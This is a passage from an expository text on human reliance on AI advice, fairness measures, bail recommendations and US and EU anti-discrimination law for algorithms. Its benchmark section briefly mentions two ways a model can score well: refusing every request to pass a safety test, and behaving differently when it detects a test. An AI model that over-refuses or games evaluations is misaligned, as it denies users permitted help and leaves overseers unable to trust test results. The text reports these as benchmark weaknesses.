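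*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure used in research on reliance, the weight of advice. It is the share of the gap between people's first answer and the advice that they close when they revise their answer. If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 25%. Whether the loan officer should have moved further depends on whether the score was right, which the weight of advice does not measure.

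Researchers now usually study appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overriding right advice is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both in an experiment with 240 people who had some experience of used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers picked the cars so that the advice matched the verdict of three car experts exactly 75% of the time. The table shows the results for participants who saw only the model's overall advice, as shares of all their decisions.

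| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 50.8% | 14.1% (over-reliance) |
| Overridden | 24.2% (under-reliance) | 10.9% |
| Total | 75% | 25% |

Two rates summarize the table:

share of right advice followed = 50.8/75 = 68%

share of wrong advice overridden = 10.9/25 = 44%.

A person who followed all the advice would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. These participants made the right decision 62% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed all the advice. Their overrides were still better than chance. Across the whole experiment, people overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, while someone overriding at random would have overridden right advice three times as often as wrong advice.

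A weakness of the two rates is that someone who agrees with the advice may have thought the same before seeing it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that takes people's initial answers into account. Participants decide alone, see the advice and then decide again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

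Suppose a recruiter assesses 100 applicants in this way.

| First opinion | Advice | Applicants | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The recruiter rarely changes his mind. His relative AI reliance is 5/20, or 25%, and his relative self-reliance is 8/10, or 80%. He usually agrees with the algorithm because they reached the same view separately. The simpler rates make him appear to rely too heavily on it, since he follows 65 of 80 pieces of correct advice, or 81%, and overrides 8 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 40%. An employer who saw only these rates might train him to be more sceptical, when he needs to take the advice more seriously.

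Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler approach, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues and two used a third, which makes results hard to compare. The newer measure also requires people to make their own decision before they see the advice, and this may change how they treat it. In practice, a caseworker usually sees the score as soon as they open a file.

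### Whether explanations help

Many developers hope explanations will help people spot bad advice. Mishra and colleagues gave some participants a written explanation of the advice. Others saw two extra assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. A fourth group got both the explanation and the extra assessments.

The people who got both additions followed 77% of right advice, compared with 68% for people who saw only the overall advice, but they overrode only 35% of wrong advice, compared with 44%. They were more willing to agree with the advice but no better at telling whether it was right. They were 13 percentage points more likely to follow advice when it was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was 12 points for people who saw only the overall advice.

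Their decisions improved from 62% right to 67% because they agreed with the advice more often and most of it was right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right less than about 47% of the time, the additions would have led to more mistakes.

The written explanations probably did less harm than the extra assessments. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, with no detectable change in how much wrong advice they overrode. The extra assessments led people to follow right advice more often by about the same amount, but also to override significantly less wrong advice. They changed behaviour only when the assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. Participants seem to have taken this agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that agreement did not indicate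 whether it was.

Other experiments also found that explanations changed how much people relied on advice without making them better judges of it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples accepted more correct advice than people given feature-based explanations, but were worse at resisting wrong advice. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the reverse from an image-classification experiment with 126 people. Explanations shown with confidence scores made participants better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at accepting correct advice. The second result might appeal to a hospital worried mainly about over-reliance, but not to one whose doctors ignore a good model.

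The review by Raees and Papangelis has similar findings. Explanations based on examples or on the features behind a score had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did showing the model's uncertainty. Getting a second opinion helped, as did cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. This takes extra effort, which an office with too many files may not be able to spare. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers, so the results may not hold for experienced judges or doctors.

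People can also stop looking for other evidence once they have an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could consult an AI system about medical questions checked facts much less often and did worse.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Decision-makers can create a disparity that a score does not have if they rely on the score more for one group than for another. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations against money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The recommendations were based on a 12-question checklist that gave each arrested person a risk score from 0 to 24. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges learned only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, while the checklist stayed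 the same.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared about 142,000 bail decisions from before and after the law took effect. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, served as the comparison group. Before the law, judges had waived money bail for 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendations raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for eligible white defendants but only 9.4 points for eligible Black defendants. The gap appeared even among defendants with identical scores.

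Most of this difference came from variation between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial gap in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendations less, for defendants of both races.

Suppose, for example, that one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows the recommendation against money bail 60% of the time. Another county has 50 of each, and its judge follows it 40% of the time. Neither judge treats the two races differently, but across both counties, 74 of 140 white defendants (53%) avoid money bail, compared with 26 of 60 Black defendants (43%).

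An auditor who examined only Kentucky's checklist would have missed most of the racial gap in who avoided money bail. Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid it. If every judge had followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average.

It is less clear why the judges differed. Albright suggests that a recommendation influences judges partly because the legislature shares the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge could therefore follow the recommendation without trusting the score any more than before. Judges in racially mixed counties may have felt that it protected them less from blame. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether a county was rural, so some other difference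 between urban and rural counties may be responsible.

In a 2025 revision, Albright lowered the estimate of the recommendations' overall effect near the cut-off from about 50% to 30–40%. The law had also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring, so the recommendations did not cause all of the change. This requirement could also affect the comparison by race.

The study also cannot show which judges relied on the recommendations appropriately. Advice about a car's price is right or wrong, but advice to waive money bail for everyone below 14 points reflects the legislature's view of how much risk is acceptable. A judge who disagrees with that view may override the recommendation without having misjudged the defendant. Defendants with the same score still have reason to object if their chance of going home depends on the county where they were arrested.

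### Ranking language models

Researchers have tried to measure the trustworthiness of language models directly. A trustworthiness benchmark is a collection of tests that check, for example, whether a model gives true answers, keeps personal data private, avoids stereotypes and refuses dangerous requests. Researchers score each model on each test, combine its scores into one number and rank the models by that number.

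The ranking depends on the weights. Suppose two models get these scores out of 100.

| | Truthfulness | Privacy | Fairness | Average | Average with fairness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 62.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 66.75 |

Model A comes first if the three qualities count equally, but falls behind Model B if fairness counts double. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment, because it lets ten extra points for privacy make up for ten points lost on fairness. A bank choosing a model to assess loan applications would probably reject that trade-off, while a company that wants summaries of its own reports might accept it.

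Benchmark designers can give one quality more weight than another by accident. If they average four tests of fairness and one of privacy, fairness counts four times as much as privacy. Even with one test of each, if every model scores between 95 and 99 for privacy but between 20 and 80 for fairness, the fairness scores will largely determine the ranking. Designers can also reward the wrong behaviour. A test that only checks for dangerous advice gives full marks to a model that refuses every request, although such a model isn't useful.

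Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* that designing such measures involves trade-offs between values. Mehrotra and colleagues add that no fact determines how many points of explainability are worth one point of performance. They want developers to explain which qualities they chose, how they measured them and why they combined them as they did. Publishing the separate scores would also let users apply their own weights.

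*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced the TrustGen benchmark, reported that leading models generally did well and that the gap between the best of them had narrowed. Some models that anyone can download matched or beat proprietary ones. When scores are this close, small changes in how they are weighted can reorder the top of the table, so a difference of one or two places is little help in choosing a model.

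A good score is also only indirect evidence of how a model will behave in a particular job. A model that avoids stereotypes in a set of test questions may still be biased when given a realistic employer's prompt, like the chatbots tested as recruiters. The score is even weaker evidence if the model can detect a test, because it may behave differently when it doesn't detect one.

### Asking the public

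Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, in a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust it, compared with 39% in advanced ones. These answers cover everything from chatbots to medical software, so they don't show what people think of any particular system, such as an algorithm that screens benefit claims.

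In the same survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. These employees might check even less if they trusted AI more, which is a reason to be cautious about treating low trust as a problem to solve, as governments and companies often do.

More trust is an improvement only where systems deserve it, so a fall in average trust can be an improvement too. Suppose a country uses two algorithms, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and half the public trusts each. After the government publishes their error rates, 60% of people trust the first and 30% trust the second. Average trust has fallen from 50% to 45%, but people are now better at telling the good system from the bad one. A survey about trust in AI in general would show only the decline.

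## How law and technical standards define unfair bias

When a rejected applicant sues an employer over its hiring software, a court has to settle what bias means by deciding which differences between groups count against the employer and which justifications are good enough. American and European lawmakers have made different choices, and in the United States the rules are changing fast.

### Treatment and impact

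American employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The state attorneys general's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for jobs that people without them did well. The requirement kept out far more Black applicants than white ones. In 1991 Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains.

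Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the three steps of an impact case:

1. The applicants show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

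For the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring algorithm's ratio is 0.64, so the employer would have to select at least 40 people from group B, instead of 32, to reach 0.8.

The rule is a rough guide. If an employer hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. If it hires 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 45% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.9, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The Guidelines therefore let agencies discount gaps based on small numbers and act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant. The ratio can also make a gap look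 small. If 95% of one group and 80% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.84, although people in the second group are four times as likely to fail.

An algorithm that fails the four-fifths rule may still be lawful. At the second step, the employer could point out that its algorithm selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. If the records of who is qualified are sound, this is good evidence that the algorithm measures something the job requires. At the third step, the applicants could point to the equally accurate model that selected 46 people from group A and 36 from group B. Its ratio of 0.78 is still below four-fifths but clearly better.

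American courts applying disparate impact law therefore use selection rates to decide when an employer must justify a practice, and then consider how well the practice serves the job. The three steps do not require equal error rates or predictive parity, though an employer might offer either as evidence.

Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarizes a paper that matches three sources of bias to three legal theories. A discriminatory rule that someone deliberately wrote into the code falls under disparate treatment. A pattern that a model learned from skewed records falls under disparate impact. An untested design choice, such as which outcome to predict, falls under a duty to investigate, which the law has barely developed. A defence that works against one theory may fail against another. An employer whose model never used applicants'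 race can answer a claim of disparate treatment, but that answer does not justify a ratio of 0.64 under disparate impact.

### When the remedy is also discrimination

If the employer lowered the threshold for group B alone to raise that group's selection rate, two applicants with the same score could get different results because of their group, which is disparate treatment. In 1991 Congress also banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that used group thresholds to correct its hiring algorithm, as many researchers do in experiments, would therefore take a serious legal risk.

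New Haven faced this dilemma in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2009. White firefighters had done better than Black firefighters on promotion exams, and the city threw out the results because it feared an impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer needs strong evidence that it would lose an impact case before taking such a step. The Court did not decide whether the city had also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Justice Antonin Scalia warned that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

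The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has since rescinded 1979 guidelines that described when employers could use race-conscious measures to correct an adverse impact. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

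Some remedies avoid this dilemma. If software cannot read two-column CVs and this excludes more people from group B, the employer can fix the software and still treat all applicants alike. The Court also accepted in the New Haven case that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Courts have not settled whether an employer may compare several models and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. The employer would be using people's groups to choose the model, but the model would not use them to score anyone.

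### The federal campaign against impact liability

Federal agencies used to apply both doctrines to algorithms. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Department of Justice and other agencies, said that existing law covers automated systems and that a lender cannot excuse a violation by citing the complexity of its technology.

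President Trump reversed the policy on disparate impact in an order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to give enforcement of that liability low priority. Trump argues that equality means treating people as individuals, and that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their hiring by race. He adds that fear of lawsuits stops employers from using good job tests, so applicants miss out on work that suits them.

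The Department of Justice (2025) then removed impact liability from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. It relies partly on a 2001 Supreme Court decision that the underlying statute bans only intentional discrimination. It also argues that an organization may not know about an unintended gap unless it investigates, and that the risk of liability then pushes it to use race to change the result. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the "effects test" from its credit regulation, which had included it since 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law. The Federal Trade Commission gave up impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination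 Cases*.

The most far-reaching attack came on 9 June 2026 from the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch. It concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional, and that impact liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger lists three proposed changes. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than some outside factor, caused the gap, and to find an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

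On this reading, a gap between groups matters only as evidence of intent. That would make it much harder to challenge algorithms, because a model can learn a prejudice from old records without anyone intending it, and most target variables have some plausible connection to the job. A firm could call salary a rational and convenient measure of employees' quality, even if the model rated women lower because the firm had underpaid them.

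The 14 state attorneys general who issued guidance in September 2026 defend impact liability. They argue that it removes unnecessary barriers and exposes disguised or unconscious prejudice. They stress that the law forbids only unjustified gaps, and that a president cannot rewrite an act of Congress. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the doctrine is especially useful for AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the important question about any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, and that software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The women's rights group NWLC says in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the risk of liability has led employers to evaluate their criteria more rigorously.

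Trump's order overstates the burden on employers. It describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, but the employer in the worked example could defend its algorithm by showing that it predicts who can do the job. Trump's worry about incentives is better founded, because proving that a test is valid costs money and a cautious firm may find it cheaper to quietly adjust its hiring numbers. The order gives no figures on how often this happens.

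Congress has not repealed disparate impact liability. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer quoted by SHRM, points out that the June opinion did not change the statute and that private plaintiffs can still sue. But they may have less guidance and data to rely on. In October the EEOC sent the White House a plan to rescind its hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December it voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the demographic make-up of their workforces, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies to report demographic* (2026).

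### Colorado and the Workday case

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law and called the term unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. The complaint has some merit, because an algorithm can satisfy one measure of fairness and violate another, but the law's definition relied on ideas that employers already had to understand.

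Colorado's AI Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which comes into force on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only technology that companies use to make "consequential decisions". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation. Connecticut, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

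The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and was rejected every time. The judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims that its tools had a discriminatory impact to proceed, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring impact claims over age, HR Dive (2026) reported. In June she refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*,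 2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November the company asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments that its customers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the group. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from the case do not include it.

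These arguments show how hard the first step of an impact case can be. The plaintiffs must know applicants' ages to show a gap, then separate the software's effect from the employers' own choices. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit with an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For tools that select people, this ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the worked example could publish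 a ratio of 0.64 and keep using its algorithm.

Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers in the law's first year and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

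In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but the city had relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and applicants often do not know that software has screened them. Even a published ratio can mislead, because an average over many positions can hide large gaps in some of them, as it did with pymetrics.

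### Bias as political slant

In July 2025 Trump signed a separate order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which uses a different meaning of bias. It requires large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

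This kind of bias concerns the content of a model's answers rather than how it classifies people, so a confusion matrix cannot reveal it. The two meanings of bias can also conflict. Suppose an image generator draws every doctor as a man, and its developer adjusts it to draw some as women. Someone who wants equal representation will say the model has become less biased, but a federal agency might say it has become more biased, because the order counts the manipulation of "racial or sexual representation" as part of DEI.

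Critics object that the order is not neutral because it names only one dogma, associated with one side of politics. They also consider it vague, since developers have to guess which answers an agency will call partisan and could lose a contract if they guess wrong. In the order's defence, a government can choose what it buys, and a picture of a pope with the wrong sex or race is a factual mistake. The order also makes an exception for judgements that users can see, so developers can comply by disclosing them.

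### The EU's AI Act and the draft standard on bias

European equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. France's equalities regulator relied on the concept of indirect discrimination in its ruling on Facebook's job advertisements. The AI Act of 2024 also imposes duties on developers before anyone complains. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that developers must examine their data for possible sources of bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it.

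Article 10 of the EU AI Act focuses on biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers also have to state their assumptions about what their data measure. If a company used cost to represent patients' need for care, it would have to write this down, and an inspector could then question it. But Article 10 does not specify a measure of fairness or set a limit on acceptable gaps between groups.

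European data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, which developers may need for comparing groups. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes an exception where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. Developers must limit access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why they needed them and delete them after correcting the bias. Sex and age are not among the sensitive categories, so developers can compare men with women, or younger people with older ones, without the exception.

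Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act. The agreed dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices.

Much of the detail will come from technical standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Companies do not have to follow these standards. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains that if they do, authorities will presume that they comply with the Act. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026.

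According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that bias metrics cannot all be optimized at once and leaves the choice of metrics to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It must then choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

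Setting tolerances before seeing the results stops a provider from choosing a limit that its system happens to meet. The draft also requires the provider to show that its system is acceptable, rather than assume so until someone proves otherwise. Suppose the provider of the hiring algorithm allows a gap of 10 percentage points in false negative rates. The measured gap in the worked example is zero, but with only 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 17 points. A conventional test would find no evidence of bias, but a provider that had to show that the gap was below 10 points would need more data.

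Two providers could still reach opposite conclusions about the hiring algorithm, because it has equal error rates but would fail a test that requires selection rates to be within 10 points of each other. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore miss a disparity that arises from how people use a score, as happened with Kentucky's bail judges.

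Davis and Schmidt object that lawmakers have left a difficult moral question to bodies with mainly technical expertise. These bodies can either settle it themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or seek agreement among people with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. Mittelstadt adds that manufacturers play a central role in writing standards, while civil society groups often lack the resources to do more than observe. The German standards body DIN, in its entry on the draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Read literally, this might exclude bias that suits both companies. But the same sentence refers to the AI Act, which requires companies to consider people's fundamental rights regardless of what the companies want.

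Napolitano is mainly concerned that the people affected will not see these choices. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and most high-risk systems do not need an outside audit before use. A rejected applicant cannot dispute a provider's choice of equal error rates if she never learns about it.

There is a good case for leaving some choice to providers, because a single metric would not suit bail, cancer screening and job applications, and a written justification at least gives an inspector something to challenge. Mittelstadt also points out that equality bodies named by their governments can demand a system's documentation and, if it is inadequate, request further tests. An applicant could complain to one of these bodies, but she would first need a reason to suspect that the software had treated her unfairly.

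## What people and experts agree and disagree about

Almost everyone wants algorithms to be fair. Researchers who mapped AI policy documents for the Council of Europe found that justice and fairness showed "the least variation" of any principles across countries and cultures.

A principle can be popular because it doesn't settle the questions people disagree about. In Amsterdam, the officials who built the welfare-fraud model and the welfare recipients who asked them to drop it could all have signed a statement that algorithms should treat people fairly. They would have disagreed once the statement specified how to measure fairness or whether the city should score people at all.

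### Gallie's conditions

In 1956 Gallie tried to explain why some words attract both general approval and endless dispute. He gave seven conditions for what he called an essentially contested concept:

1. The word expresses a judgement of value.
2. What it describes has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
4. Its meaning can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
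5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs.
6. All sides trace their use to a shared example whose authority they accept.
7. Their competition plausibly helps to preserve or improve what was good in that example.

Gallie added the last two to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use the same word for unrelated things.

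Fairness meets most of these conditions easily. People who call a decision fair approve of it. They may judge its fairness by who gets what, how an official reached the decision or how the official treated them, and they rank these differently. Software has also widened the concept, since few people worried about every bank making the same mistake until banks could share a model. ProPublica and Northpointe each knew that the other rejected its test of fairness. A shared example is harder to find, because the best candidate, the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, is a principle.

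Bias fits Gallie's account of an essentially contested concept less well. A statistician who reports a bias of 5 percentage points is not condemning anyone, and the figure has no parts that people could rank differently. Edenberg and Wood note that scholars in different fields often use the word differently, which counts as confusion by Gallie's standard. If everyone agreed to use "bias" only as an accusation, most of the remaining disagreement would be about fairness.

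Calling something trustworthy expresses approval, and the word combines many qualities. Mehrotra and colleagues consider the concept contested. But if Ryan and the standards bodies share no example of something trustworthy, they may be discussing two different concepts. In that case, Ryan's proposal to call machines "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" would settle part of the argument.

Even when people disagree about what a concept means, some uses of it can be better than others. For example, an employer whose software rejects qualified people because of the layout of their CVs cannot justify this with any respectable theory of fairness.

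### Words, facts, values and authority

Asking what would end a disagreement can show what it is about. An engineer who follows the ISO/IEC definition will call a hiring algorithm biased because it favours qualified applicants. A manager who hears this as an accusation will stop objecting once the engineer explains the term, so they disagreed only about a word.

Better evidence would settle other disagreements, such as how much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from heavier policing, but nobody has the records to answer that question.

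Even if the COMPAS data recorded every offence correctly, some people would still prioritise predictive parity and others equal error rates, because they disagree about values.

People can also agree on a measure but disagree about who should choose it. An applicant may think equal error rates are a sensible test of hiring software but still object that the company selling the software chose the test without consulting anyone.

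### Which measure people prefer

Early experiments that asked members of the public to choose between fairness measures had mixed results. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, 2019) used a short series of adaptive tests to find the measure that best matched each participant's choices. Equal selection rates matched best in both scenarios tested, even after participants had heard about the more complicated alternatives. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarizes studies that found different preferences. In those studies, people preferred equal true and false positive rates for predicting child maltreatment, equal false positive rates for bail, and loan decisions that took account of how reliably each applicant repays.

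Participants had more choice in *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), in which 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit model using a well-known German dataset of 1,000 people. Each participant picked the features by which the model should not discriminate, then chose a fairness measure for each feature from a list of eight or invented one.

No participant chose equal selection rates, but 18 of the 128 choices were for a version that compares only people who share some relevant feature. Another 31 were for counterfactual fairness, 28 for measures that participants had made up and 20 for equal true positive rates. Twenty participants used different measures for different features, and one of them used four measures for four features.

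This does not refute Srivastava, because the tasks were different and 26 people are too few to represent the public. Luo and colleagues also left out four participants who thought fairness meant lending according to people's ability to repay, because the study was about outcomes rather than what a model should consider. Earlier loan studies found support for a similar view, so the results probably understate support for it.

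In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still want equal results when one group is harder to predict because of infra-marginality, a difference in how outcomes are distributed within the two groups. In one question, a cancer model trained only on patients of Race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on patients of Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three models trained on both races. The first was right 88% of the time for everyone, the second 83% for everyone, and the third 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

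When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the joint model. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants rated the unequal joint model highest on average. This is surprising, because 88% accuracy for everyone would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The unequal model's lead over that option was statistically weak, and participants may have used the separate models as their baseline.

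Participants also seemed to consider why the accuracy differed. If the group with better predictions also had more training data, participants rated no option clearly above the others. If that group had less training data, a shortage of data could not explain the other group's worse predictions, and participants usually rated the unequal model significantly higher.

The 85 participants were mostly young people who knew something about machine learning. Another 295 started the survey but either did not finish it or failed the quality checks. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that people always want equal figures, but it provides little evidence of what patients want.

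In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) suspect that people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, and that this idea may be wrong. They propose that a fair system must meet a formal measure of fairness and also seem fair to the people it judges. Their project is at an early stage, and they have not yet tested these ideas.

Requiring that people see an algorithm as fair is risky. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people's fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on how the researchers explained it. A lender might therefore seem fairer just by approving more loans. Asking people is more useful for finding complaints that error rates miss, such as rude treatment or having no way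 to appeal.

### Politics, race and country

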